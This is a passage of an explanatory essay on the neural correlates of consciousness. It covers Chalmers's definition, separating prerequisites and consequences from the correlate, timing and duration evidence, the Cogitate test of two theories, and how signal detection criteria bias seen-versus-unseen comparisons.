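# Separating the neural correlates of consciousness from their prerequisites and consequences, and the case for more than one correlate

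## What is being looked for, and what gets mixed up with it

The neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) is the smallest set of neural events that is enough, given normal background conditions, for a specific conscious experience, such as seeing a face or hearing a tone. Neuroscientists have looked for it since about 1990, mostly in vision. They usually record brain activity while a person sees something and again while the same person fails to see it, then compare the recordings.

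This work has produced many candidates and little agreement. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, find no consensus even on whether the correlates include the prefrontal cortex, the region at the very front of the brain. Part of the problem is the procedure. A person who sees a faint picture may have been paying closer attention just before it appeared, and may afterwards remember it, think about it and press a button to report it. These processes also differ between the two kinds of trial, and none of them is necessarily the experience itself.

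### What counts as a correlate

Francis Crick, a molecular biologist, and Christof Koch, a neuroscientist, gave the search its modern form. At the time, most work in neuroscience and cognitive science left out consciousness. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) assumed that at any moment some brain activity goes with consciousness and some does not, and asked how the two differ. They refused to define consciousness, because they thought a definition at that stage would mislead. They started with vision because physiologists already knew a good deal about the visual system and because it is fairly similar in humans and the higher primates.

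They did not say what makes something a correlate. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2000) defined an NCC as a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness, so that a given state of the system is sufficient, under specified conditions, for the matching conscious state. Koch (2004) defined it more briefly as the smallest group of neural events that together suffice for one particular experience, given the right enabling conditions. Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012) adopted Koch's definition in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*.

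Suppose the candidate correlate for the experience of seeing a face is a group of cells in the temporal lobe. Their activity is sufficient if the person has the experience whenever the cells fire in a certain pattern, even when an electrode triggers the firing and there is no face in the room. The person might also be able to have the experience without them. Chalmers deliberately did not require a correlate to be necessary, because two separate systems might each be sufficient for pain, for example, and both should then count as correlates even though neither is necessary.

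Sufficiency alone is too broad a criterion. The state of the whole brain is sufficient for seeing the face, and so is the state of the face cells plus any neighbouring cells. The definition therefore requires the correlate to be "minimal", meaning that no smaller part of it is sufficient by itself.

Without the clause about background conditions, no candidate would qualify. If someone cut out the face cells, kept them alive in a jar and made them fire in the same pattern, almost nobody would expect an experience of a face to occur in the jar. The cells are enough only inside a working brain, with its oxygen, arousal and connections. These conditions can be confused with the correlate itself. Crick and Koch wrote that locating consciousness in the midbrain system that activates the cortex is a little like taking the power supply for the characteristic part of a television.

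Chalmers distinguished the total NCC from the core NCC. The total NCC is everything the experience physically requires, so it is sufficient by itself, and it would include a large share of the brain. The core NCC leaves out the background conditions and includes only the part whose states vary with the experience, with one state for a face and another for a house. Researchers who say "the NCC" without qualification nearly always mean the core NCC.

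Experiments depend heavily on which conditions count as normal. In everyday seeing, activity in the retina, the first visual area of the cortex (V1) and the later visual areas all matches what the person sees, because they form a causal chain. Judged on everyday cases alone, even the retina might seem to be a correlate. Chalmers therefore required the match to hold for unusual inputs and small amounts of direct brain stimulation as well. He did not require it to hold after brain damage, because a lesion can change the brain's architecture and so move the correlate. He still counts lesion studies as evidence, but only indirect evidence.

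The definition doesn't guarantee that there is just one correlate. Seeing and hearing may have different correlates, and so may different aspects of seeing. One kind of experience may also have two minimal systems, each sufficient to produce it on its own. Chalmers left the number of correlates for experiments to determine, though some philosophers doubt the assumptions behind the framework.

"Consciousness" can mean being conscious at all, as opposed to being in dreamless sleep or under an anaesthetic, or it can mean being conscious of something specific, such as a face rather than a house. The two may have quite different correlates. On the evidence available in 2000, Chalmers thought it plausible that the overall state involves the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, or its exchanges with the cortex, while specific contents depend on processes in the cortex. Any neural state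 could in principle be the correlate of an overall state such as dreaming, but the correlate of a specific content, such as seeing horizontal lines, should itself represent that content, for instance through cells that respond to horizontal lines. Most experiments, and most of the dispute over what the correlate is, concern contents.

### Comparing seen with unseen

The standard way to look for the correlate of a content is the contrastive method, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1989. The experimenter keeps the stimulus as constant as possible while the experience varies, sorts the trials by what the subject reports, and compares brain activity on seen and unseen trials. The brain processes even an unseen stimulus to some degree, but this processing should occur on both kinds of trial and cancel out in the comparison. On the original reasoning, the remaining activity is the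 NCC.

Experimenters have several ways of making the same stimulus visible at one time and invisible at another:

- In masking, a second image (the mask) comes so close before or after a brief picture that the picture often goes unseen. Many experimenters controlled visibility by changing the timing or length of the mask, which means that their seen and unseen trials also differed physically.
- A near-threshold stimulus is so weak that people detect it on some trials and miss it on others, with nothing on the screen changing in between. Stockart and colleagues describe a shift in recent years towards designs of this kind, which avoid the physical difference that masks introduce.
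- In the attentional blink, people search a rapid stream of images for two targets. They often miss the second if it comes a few hundred milliseconds after the first, because the first still occupies their attention.
- In binocular rivalry, each eye gets a different image. People mostly see one image, then the other, then the first again, while both images stay exactly as they were.
- In inattentional blindness, people busy with a task fail to notice something they did not expect. The experimenter then tells them about it and shows it again, and compares the brain's response before and after they knew.

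Binocular rivalry gave the field one of its early successes. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to press different bars for different images, then showed each eye a different image. In Chalmers's illustration, which uses horizontal and vertical gratings, many V1 cells tuned to vertical lines kept firing while the monkey reported horizontal ones. In the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, almost all the relevant cells fired for the image the monkey reported and almost none for the other. Chalmers took this as a reason to doubt V1. He was more cautious about the inferior temporal cortex, calling it a natural candidate but granting that the correlate might lie further along the pathway. In general, a few mismatches with the experience count more against a system than a few matches count for it, because the definition requires the system to match in other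 cases too.

The instrument determines what an experimenter can compare. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. It locates activity well but times it poorly. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp from one millisecond to the next, but quite different patterns of brain activity can produce the same reading. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields that the brain's currents produce, also with fine timing but with little sensitivity to structures below the cortex. Intracranial recording measures electrical activity directly through electrodes on or in the brain, sometimes from single neurons. It is usually done in people with epilepsy, whose doctors choose the electrode sites for medical reasons.

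Two EEG signals recur throughout the debate. Researchers obtain them by aligning recordings to the moment a stimulus appears, averaging over many trials, and comparing the averages for seen and unseen trials. About 200 milliseconds after a visual stimulus, the voltage at the back of the head is more negative on seen trials, a difference called the visual awareness negativity (VAN). From about 300 milliseconds, a positive voltage called the P3b spreads over central and parietal sites, the top of the head and the area behind it. Many researchers have taken the P3b as a sign that a stimulus has reached consciousness. *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness* (Lepauvre and Melloni, 2021) describes one of their reasons, a masking result in which the P3b correlated best with people's own ratings of how visible the stimulus was.

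The VAN suggests a fairly early correlate at the back of the brain, while the P3b suggests a later and more widespread one. Findings of both kinds have accumulated. Aru and colleagues list some experiments in which seen and unseen trials start to differ at stimulus onset or around 100 milliseconds later, and others in which they don't differ until after 300 milliseconds.

### Prerequisites, consequences and the correlate proper

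Aru and colleagues thought these results were contradictory only if the difference between seen and unseen trials is a single thing. They divided it into three parts. The correlate proper is the process that directly corresponds to the experience. A prerequisite (NCC-pr) helps determine whether the stimulus becomes conscious, and a consequence (NCC-co) occurs because it did. Neither is part of the correlate proper. De Graaf, Hsieh and Sack independently made the same division in 2012.

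Binocular rivalry gives an example of a prerequisite. The cells that respond to the visible image and the cells that respond to the hidden one inhibit each other. As the first group tires, it inhibits the second less, and the hidden image becomes visible. This mutual inhibition differs between periods when a given image is visible and periods when it is hidden, so comparing those periods will pick up the difference. The inhibition helps determine which image the person sees, but it is not part of what is sufficient for seeing it.

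Attention is another example, as are chance fluctuations in how readily neurons respond. No single prerequisite has to be necessary. For example, attention may make the difference in one experiment and a random fluctuation in another. Background conditions such as a supply of oxygen are necessary, but they are present on both seen and unseen trials, so they cancel out when the two are compared. Prerequisites remain in the comparison because they vary from trial to trial.

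If consciousness does anything, such as letting people hold on to information, store it in long-term memory or act on it deliberately, then its consequences will occur on seen trials and be missing or weaker on unseen ones. Most theories give consciousness a function of this kind, so those who accept them should expect consequences in every contrast between seen and unseen trials. The experiment adds another consequence by requiring subjects to report what they saw.

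This concern predates the terminology. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, points out that he and Antti Revonsuo had asked, years before 2012, how science would tell neural activity that merely correlates with consciousness from activity that constitutes it. Miller started from binocular rivalry, in which activity in many parts of the brain changes with what the person sees. Some of it may lie upstream of the activity that makes up the experience, and some downstream. His *On the correlation/constitution distinction problem (and other hard problems)* (2007) treats telling correlation from constitution as a hard problem separate from the more famous one of why brain processes come with experience at all.

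Miller was also more pessimistic. He argued that recording, blocking and stimulating neural activity all fail to show which activity is constitutive, and that science might need entirely new methods, though he saw no reason yet to call the problem insoluble. Aru and colleagues doubted that any single experiment could isolate the correlate proper, but still considered the contrastive method sound and proposed to refine it.

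### A consequence that looks like a correlate

Neurons in the medial temporal lobe show how closely a consequence can follow experience. This region, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, includes the hippocampus and has a central role in memory. Some of its cells are highly selective in what they respond to. *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, a methodological review, describes one that fired to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places.

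For *Human single-neuron responses at the threshold of conscious recognition* (2008), Quian Quiroga, Mukamel and colleagues recorded from this region in five patients. They flashed pictures of familiar people, landmarks and animals for 33, 66, 132 or 264 milliseconds, followed each picture with a mask, and asked whether the patient had recognised it. Of the 440 units they recorded (single neurons or small clusters), 68 responded to at least one picture. One neuron responded selectively to pictures of the World Trade Center. When these were shown for 66 milliseconds, the patient recognised the towers on three of eight trials. Between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the neuron fired five to eight times on each trial with recognition and not at all on the trials without it.

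Longer exposure cannot explain this, because the picture and its duration were the same on all eight trials. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found the same effect across 29 responses with equal numbers of recognised and unrecognised trials at a single duration. A researcher who used only the contrastive method would have to consider these cells excellent candidates for the NCC.

Yet people who have lost the medial temporal lobe still see what is in front of them, though they later have no memory of it. Crick and Koch had already remarked that a person with complete damage to the hippocampal system on both sides seems to keep most aspects of consciousness. Aru and colleagues therefore classed the region's responses as consequences of conscious perception, part of storing what the person has just seen. Quian Quiroga and colleagues likewise held that the region turns percepts into memories and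 has no part in recognition itself, and the later review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reaches the same conclusion.

The phrase "all-or-none", which both papers use, describes the best cells better than the whole population. Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested how well the firing on a single trial could reveal whether the patient had recognised the picture. The median score was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Reber, Faber and colleagues, 2017) found that these neurons also fire for their preferred image when the person does not see it, but more weakly, later and with less consistent timing.

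Chalmers's reasoning also complicates the lesion evidence. If an experience survives damage to an area, that does not directly show that the area played no part in it before, since the damaged brain may now support the experience in another way. The inference that this region played no part is still a good one, because much separate work ties the region to memory, which is what the patients lose. Few of the other areas whose activity differs between seen and unseen trials have such a clear function or are known to have been lost in patients who can still see.

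### Experience, access and the main theories

Whether something is a consequence of consciousness or part of it depends partly on what "consciousness" means. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two senses. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state, such as seeing red. Access consciousness is the availability of mental content for reasoning, reporting and controlling action.

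The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) explains that a person who reports an experience shows access to it, so access provides much of the evidence for theories of consciousness. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) went further and treated reportable experience as the mark of conscious processing. Those who think consciousness simply is access count the spread of a content to the systems for memory and report as part of the correlate proper, while those who think experience can occur without that spread count it as a consequence. Block takes the second view and argues that experience and access each have their own correlates.

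The four main families of theory differ over where to look for the correlate. In Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, a percept becomes conscious when later sensory areas send signals back to earlier ones, so the correlate lies in sensory cortex. In global workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when a largely frontal and parietal network makes it available across the brain. Higher-order theorists hold that a sensory representation becomes conscious only when the brain also represents that representation, which in most versions involves the prefrontal cortex. Proponents of integrated information theory identify consciousness with information that a system integrates as a whole, and expect the correlate in a "hot zone" at the back of the brain that spans temporal, parietal and occipital cortex.

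Early contrastive experiments encouraged several of these theories, but their results can be read differently once prerequisites and consequences are separated from the correlate itself. Lepauvre and Melloni observe that prefrontal activity on seen trials may reflect report, task performance or memory, while early activity in sensory areas may reflect attention or expectation. The P3b could then be a consequence and the VAN a prerequisite, or either could belong to the correlate proper. Comparing seen with unseen trials is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

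## Why the order of events in the brain does not separate them

The order of events in the brain does not separate the correlate itself from its prerequisites and consequences, because these processes can overlap in time and nobody has an independent measure of when an experience starts. A researcher who treated the earliest differences between seen and unseen trials as prerequisites, the latest as consequences, and whatever lay between as the correlate could therefore misclassify them.

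### The first half-second

Signals from the eye reach V1 roughly 50 milliseconds after a picture appears, then pass through later visual areas, whose cells respond to increasingly complex features. Researchers call this first pass the forward sweep. A summary on the research site preLights, *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone* (2026), says that the sweep ends at about 100 to 150 milliseconds and that researchers broadly agree it occurs without awareness.

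By then, later areas have begun to send signals back to earlier ones, and this recurrent exchange continues for hundreds of milliseconds. The VAN occurs during this period. Frontal and parietal areas become strongly involved from roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds, when the P3b also starts to build.

These are stages only in a loose sense. Visual areas are still active when the frontal lobes become active, and some frontal activity comes much sooner than the scheme implies. Stockart and colleagues describe recordings from 31 patients who listened to faint sounds. When the patients heard a sound, activity rose in part of the right frontal lobe as early as 25 milliseconds after the sound began, and only then spread to the auditory cortex.

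### Early or late?

Studies disagree about when seen and unseen trials first differ, and their results fall at opposite ends of this sequence. Pins and ffytche (2003) reported a difference at around 100 milliseconds, when the forward sweep is barely over. According to Aru and colleagues, Del Cul and colleagues (2007) and Gaillard and colleagues (2009) were among those who found differences only after 300 milliseconds. If the first difference marks the start of the experience, the two groups disagree by a factor of three about when it starts.

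The split is less clear than these figures suggest. Gaillard and colleagues recorded from inside the brains of ten patients and compared responses to words hidden by a mask with responses to unmasked words. According to Stockart and colleagues' summary, the early response in the occipital and temporal lobes was the same for both. From 200 milliseconds, the same sites responded more strongly to the unmasked words. The prefrontal cortex also showed sustained activity for these words, and activity in distant areas became more synchronised. Whether this counts as a late result depends on which signal a researcher takes as the mark of consciousness.

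The time at which a difference first becomes detectable also depends partly on the number of trials and the quality of the recording, because the difference has to stand out from the noise. A weak difference at 100 milliseconds could be present in two experiments but reach statistical significance in only one.

Aru and colleagues suggested that some early differences are prerequisites and some late ones are consequences. If so, both groups could have measured real differences without either having timed the correlate itself. This is plausible, but we would still need a rule for deciding which differences are prerequisites, which are consequences, and which are the correlate.

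### Why no cut-off time works

The only safe rule based on timing is that a difference between seen and unseen trials that exists before the stimulus appears must be a prerequisite, since nobody can yet be experiencing the stimulus. After that, timing is much less useful, because a prerequisite can continue during the experience. For example, attention may help a faint picture become visible and then stay on it for as long as the person sees it. Researchers could exclude prerequisites by showing a picture for a long time and studying the later part of the experience, but only if prerequisites stop once they have triggered the correlate. Aru and colleagues point out that too little is known about how long prerequisites last to rely on this.

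Activity two seconds after a 30-millisecond flash is almost certainly a consequence of the experience, but the dispute is about the first 500 milliseconds. The medial temporal cells that respond to familiar faces and landmarks start to fire at about 300 milliseconds. If their firing is a consequence, as the memory evidence suggests, then consequences begin well within the period in which most researchers look for the correlate.

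Many experiments also involve more than one stimulus. In masking, the picture and the mask each have prerequisites, a correlate and consequences, and these overlap in time. In binocular rivalry, the images stay on throughout, so the correlate of what a person sees now can coincide with the consequences of what they saw a moment ago and the prerequisites of what they will see next.

Activity in the medial temporal lobe seems to follow experience after a flash, but it can precede experience in rivalry. In a rivalry experiment that Stockart and colleagues describe, cells there began to signal the coming image more than a second before people reported the switch. People take some time to report a change, but a second is long for a button press, and Stockart and colleagues take the result as evidence of unconscious representation.

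### A toy timeline

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a picture appears at 0 milliseconds, and a prerequisite, a correlate and a consequence of consciously seeing it each occur on every trial in which the participant sees it and on no other trial. Each adds one unit to the recorded signal for as long as it lasts. The table gives two possible timings for the three events.

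| Process | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | −100 to 250 ms | −100 to 700 ms |
| Correlate proper | 180 to 400 ms | 180 to 250 ms |
| Consequence | 300 to 700 ms | 300 to 400 ms |

In version A, subtracting the unseen trials from the seen ones leaves a difference of one unit from −100 to 180 milliseconds, two units until 250, one until 300, two until 400 and one until 700. This difference lasts 800 milliseconds, with no gap to mark the change from one process to another.

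The steps in the curve do not show where the boundaries are, because version B produces exactly the same curve. In that version the prerequisite lasts throughout, and the correlate takes up 70 milliseconds instead of 220.

Start times also vary between real trials. Suppose the correlate in version A starts up to 75 milliseconds earlier or later than before, with every start time in that range equally likely, and the consequence always starts 120 milliseconds after the correlate. The correlate now starts between 105 and 255 milliseconds, and the consequence between 225 and 375. Averaging over trials turns most of the steps into slopes. At 240 milliseconds, the consequence has already started on the fastest tenth of trials, while the correlate has not started on the slowest tenth. A cut-off at that point would put part of each process on the wrong side, even though the correlate comes before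 the consequence on every trial.

Some researchers have still tried to use onset times to separate the processes. In another study that Stockart and colleagues review, patients looked at faint gratings and had to wait 650 milliseconds before they could prepare an answer. The onset times of activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex fell into two clusters, and the researchers suggested that the earlier cluster relates to consciousness and the later one to what follows it. The two clusters are a good reason to think there are two kinds of response, but their timing doesn't establish that the earlier kind is the correlate, since it could just as well be a prerequisite or a quick consequence.

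### Experiences settled after the stimulus has gone

Even the delay before a stimulus becomes visible may vary. In *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception*, Sergent, Wyart and colleagues (2013) asked whether what a person experiences is settled in the first 100 to 150 milliseconds or can still be changed by something later.

Their participants looked at the centre of a screen with an empty circle on either side. Faint stripes appeared in one circle for 50 milliseconds, and the participants then reported their direction. One circle also dimmed, which drew attention to its side. The dimming came at one of several moments, from 400 milliseconds before the stripes to 400 milliseconds after them (Mind Hacks, *A retrospective editing of consciousness*, 2013). Dimming the circle with the stripes improved perception of them, even when the dimming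 came after the stripes had disappeared.

The late cue seems to have given people some information about targets they would otherwise have missed altogether, rather than sharpening their memory of stripes they had seen anyway. In *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016) asked people to match the orientation of the target. Their model treats each answer either as a guess, which can fall at any angle, or as a real judgement, which scatters around the true angle, and estimates the share of guesses and the width of the scatter separately. A sharper memory should narrow the scatter, but late cues worked almost entirely by reducing the share of guesses.

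The effect doesn't depend on one laboratory or one type of cue. *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception* (2024), by Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues in Vienna, found that people relied more on late cues as the target became harder to see. *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets* (2019) found that sounds also work as cues. Its researchers had expected late cues to slow responses, because conscious processing would start later, but cues on the correct side made responses faster.

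In *Neural correlates of conscious perception can be triggered by retrospective attention*, Sergent, Stockart and colleagues (2024) used MEG to record brain activity while a sound directed attention to the likely side of a faint target. When the sound came first, seeing the target was accompanied by a wave of activity in visual cortex at around 200 milliseconds and a more sustained reactivation at around 500, which occurred only for seen targets. When the sound came after the target, the timing of the early wave did not change, but the reactivation followed the sound, 400 to 900 milliseconds after the target. Sounds as late as 900 milliseconds still improved detection.

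The activity most closely tied to seeing thus shifted by hundreds of milliseconds while the target stayed the same. Melloni and colleagues found in 2011 that expectation can also shift such latencies. If the reactivation is the correlate, researchers can't assume that it occurs at the same time after the stimulus in other experiments.

Slow processing can also occur without any cue. In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci, 2026), people watched a stream of lines with small sideways offsets shown at different moments. The brain unconsciously combines such offsets into a single percept over several hundred milliseconds. A distinct EEG pattern accompanied the combined percept about 400 to 600 milliseconds after the stream began. This pattern also accompanied people's reports, so it could include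 consequences of consciousness.

A defender of an early correlate could reply that people may have experienced the faint stripes at once, but very briefly, and would have lost the experience without the cue. The cue would then have made an existing experience available for report instead of creating one. The shift in guessing rates can't exclude this, because people would guess whether they had completely lost the experience or never had it. The cueing results show fairly convincingly that access can be determined late, but concluding the same about experience requires the further assumption that people had no experience they could not report.

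Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues flashed a word for 12 to 48 milliseconds among masks and played a second word about 200 milliseconds after the first had gone. preLights, in a summary with the same title as the study, reports that when the two words were related in meaning, people were better at detecting and identifying the hidden word, but no better at saying whether it was in capitals. A cue given before the word improved both. Late access to a word's meaning without its appearance is strong evidence against a fixed deadline for access, but weaker evidence about when seeing happens, because knowing which word was there may not be a visual experience.

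### Duration as a test

How long activity lasts may be more informative than when it starts. A person who looks at a face for a second and a half seems to see it for all of that time. A correlate should last as long as the experience, so activity that stops after 300 milliseconds while the experience continues looks like a poor candidate. Researchers can check this by showing clearly visible pictures for different lengths of time, which also produce much stronger brain responses than faint ones.

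Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics during sustained conscious visual perception*, analysed recordings from ten epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. The patients looked at faces, watches, other objects and animals for 300 to 1,500 milliseconds. They pressed a button only for rare targets, and the researchers excluded those trials. While the picture was still visible, the average response in both visual and frontal areas fell by about 80 per cent from its peak within 900 milliseconds. No area's response seemed to stay strong for as long as the experience lasted.

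Vishne and colleagues also examined the pattern of activity across electrodes. They trained classifiers, programs that learn to recognise a category from the recordings, to tell faces from watches. In the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate for as long as the picture was shown. The information faded about 230 to 450 milliseconds after the picture disappeared. A classifier trained on the first moments of a picture also worked on later ones, so the pattern remained stable while the response weakened. In prefrontal and parietal cortex, classifiers succeeded only between about 150 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, regardless of how long it stayed on. Information about individual pictures followed a similar course, though the frontal and parietal results were noisier.

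Sparse coverage of the frontal lobes doesn't obviously explain the contrast, because the visual areas still showed sustained information when Vishne and colleagues used only as many electrodes there as in the frontal lobes. The prefrontal cortex might still hold information at sites without electrodes, in slower rhythms or in temporary changes at synapses. The researchers therefore put less weight on not finding sustained information there than on finding it in the visual areas.

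A deeper objection to the test is that experience may only seem continuous. If two discs of different colours flash one after the other in different places, people see a single disc that moves and changes colour on the way. They can't know the second colour until the second disc appears, so the brain must fill in the middle afterwards. Some researchers conclude that consciousness consists of separate moments, each covering a stretch of time. A short burst of frontal activity could then determine what a person experiences until the next update. Vishne and colleagues leave both options open, matching sustained sensory activity with continuous experience and brief frontal activity with discrete experience.

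### The Cogitate test of two theories

The largest direct test of theories of consciousness so far was based on the same design. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. The Cogitate Consortium did this for global workspace theory and integrated information theory, and theory-neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

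The study had 256 participants: 120 in fMRI scanners, 102 in MEG and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. They saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, in three orientations. In each block they looked for two target images. When the targets were a face and an object, for example, letters were irrelevant to the task. In other blocks, faces and objects were irrelevant. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant pictures.

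The two camps made different predictions about duration:

- Supporters of integrated information theory expected activity at the back of the brain to carry the content for as long as the experience lasted.
- Supporters of global workspace theory expected a brief burst of prefrontal activity, which they call ignition, 300 to 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. In between, the brain would hold the content without detectable activity.

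At the back of the brain, information that distinguished faces from objects lasted through the longest presentations, as integrated information theorists had predicted. But activity tracked the picture's duration at only 25 of the 657 electrodes there, and at 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces. Information about orientation faded within half a second, although people presumably still saw which way a face was turned. Integrated information theorists had also predicted sustained synchrony between early and later visual areas, which the consortium did not find. It considered this the most direct challenge to the theory, but noted that few electrodes lay in the earliest visual areas.

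In the prefrontal cortex, many electrodes responded when a picture appeared, and the recordings briefly carried information about its category. None of the 655 electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. A less constrained search found one that responded at both moments, but earlier than predicted. Poor sensitivity probably does not explain the missing bursts, since the same analysis found paired responses in visual cortex, and the prefrontal response to the picture's appearance was strong. The prefrontal recordings also contained no information about which individual face or object was on the screen. Only MEG showed any sign of information about orientation there, and that signal may have leaked from areas further back.

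Supporters of both theories replied. Those of integrated information theory valued the move beyond comparing seen with unseen towards explaining how an experience feels. They also emphasised that they had predicted sustained activity at the back of the brain, even though neurons are well known to adapt to an unchanging stimulus. That prediction was risky and it succeeded for categories, but this doesn't make up for the missing synchrony, which is closer to what is distinctive about their theory.

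By contrast, *GNW theoretical framework*, a response to the consortium's paper, counts the burst after a picture appears as a confirmed prediction, because it came at the expected time however long the picture lasted. The response puts that time at 200 to 800 milliseconds, a wider window than the 300 to 500 milliseconds in the agreed predictions.

The missing burst at the end is harder to accommodate. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), who include supporters of both theories, address it in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They write that workspace theory predicts this burst only if the person is aware that the picture has gone. They also describe the content as actively maintained while the person is conscious of it, whereas the earlier prediction was that it would be stored silently.

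Participants had no reason to attend to when a picture ended, so some may well not have noticed. But if people experience whatever the workspace holds, and nothing updates the workspace when a face disappears, they should go on experiencing the face while looking at a blank screen. Ferrante and colleagues similarly argue that the change from a picture to a blank screen is a clear change in experience, so the workspace should have registered it somehow. Gibbons and colleagues plan to record from individual neurons in monkeys and mice, and to disrupt prefrontal activity while the animals look at or listen to long stimuli.

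All the pictures in both duration studies were visible, so neither study could separate the duration of the experience from the duration of the picture, which even cells in the retina track. The conference abstract *Investigating the neural mechanisms underlying the temporal structure of visual awareness* describes a way to separate the two, using an illusion in which a target disappears from awareness while it remains on the screen. Classifiers trained on slow brain signals detected when the target disappeared from awareness and returned, but classifiers trained on faster activity, at 30 to 60 cycles per second, kept indicating that it was present. This shows that a signal can last exactly as long as a stimulus without matching the experience. It doesn't overturn the findings of Vishne and colleagues or Cogitate's intracranial findings, which relied mainly on still faster activity, at 70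 to 150 cycles per second.

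## Sorting trials into seen and unseen

The contrastive method usually relies on people's own reports of what they saw. When the stimulus is faint, these reports depend on how cautious people are as well as on what they experience. Two people may have the same vague impression of a picture, but one says "seen" at the slightest hint and the other only when sure. Signal detection theory separates how well people detect something from how readily they say so.

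### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a faint grating appears on half of the trials and nothing appears on the rest, which researchers call catch trials. When the observer answers "seen", it is a hit if the grating was there and a false alarm if it was not. The hit rate H is the share of grating trials that are hits, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of catch trials that are false alarms.

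According to the theory, each trial produces an internal signal of some strength. Because the brain is noisy, this strength varies even when the screen is blank. On catch trials the strengths follow a bell curve, and on grating trials they follow a second bell curve, shifted upwards. The curves overlap, so a signal of middling strength could come from either kind of trial. The observer has to settle on a criterion, a strength above which to answer "seen". If both curves have the same width, the two rates are enough to work out the observer's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

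d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50 per cent gives 0, 84 per cent about 1, 16 per cent about −1 and 2.3 per cent about −2. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The value of c is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks, positive for a strict observer and negative for a lax one.

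An observer with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a c of −½(1 − 1) = 0. Another observer, with 50 per cent hits and 2.3 per cent false alarms, has a d′ of 0 − (−2) = 2 and a c of −½(0 − 2) = 1. The second observer detects gratings as well as the first, but says "seen" on 26 per cent of all trials, compared with 50 per cent for the first. Without catch trials, the experimenter would have only the hit rates, and could easily conclude that the second observer sees less.

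### How the criterion changes the neural difference

Suppose these observers, and a third with a lax criterion, all experience a grating whenever the internal signal is more than one standard deviation above its average on catch trials. Suppose also that the correlate proper is fully active during this experience and silent otherwise. The table shows what the experimenter would find on the grating trials.

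| | Lax | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 97.7% | 84% | 50% |
| False alarms | 50% | 16% | 2.3% |
| d′ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Seen" trials that include the experience | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| "Unseen" trials that include the experience | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Measured difference in the correlate, as a share of its true size | 86% | 100% | 32% |

The strict observer has a weak experience on about two-thirds of the trials sorted as unseen, so subtracting those trials removes about two-thirds of the correlate. A process that starts only when the observer decides to say "seen", such as preparing the answer, would still show its full difference. The correlate would therefore show a smaller difference than its consequences. Block relies on this possibility, together with V1 recordings by Supèr and colleagues, in his first argument for two correlates. A lax criterion causes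 the opposite error. The seen trials then include some without any experience, and the experimenter attributes whatever unconscious processing occurred on them to experience.

If brain activity instead rises smoothly with the strength of the signal, a stricter criterion raises the average activity in both groups, because it moves the weakest seen trials into the unseen group, where they are the strongest. With the numbers above, moving from the middle criterion to the strict one raises the average signal from 2.3 to 2.8 on seen trials and from 0.5 to 1.2 on unseen trials.

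In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect in simulations and then looked for it in EEG recordings. Sixteen people watched a rapid stream of line patterns and pressed a button when they saw a square made of differently oriented lines. In some blocks, each miss was followed by a tone and a small deduction from their bonus, which encouraged a lax criterion. In other blocks, each false alarm was penalized the same way, which encouraged a strict one. The average c was −0.30 in the lax blocks and 0.73 in the strict ones, while d′ differed much less, at 2.12 and 2.39.

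The researchers used classifiers to tell from activity at the back of the head whether a square had appeared. When they sorted the trials by response, the classifiers did better in the strict blocks at 266 and 430 milliseconds, but not at 137. Without sorting, the classifiers' performance did not differ reliably between the blocks. The difference therefore came from which trials were counted as seen or unseen, and it affected the period in which most researchers look for the correlate.

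All of this assumes that a reward or penalty changes the answer but not the experience. Fahrenfort and colleagues cite a survey in which about two-thirds of consciousness researchers took this view of criterion shifts caused by payoffs, though they accept that some shifts may have a perceptual origin.

### Ways of asking

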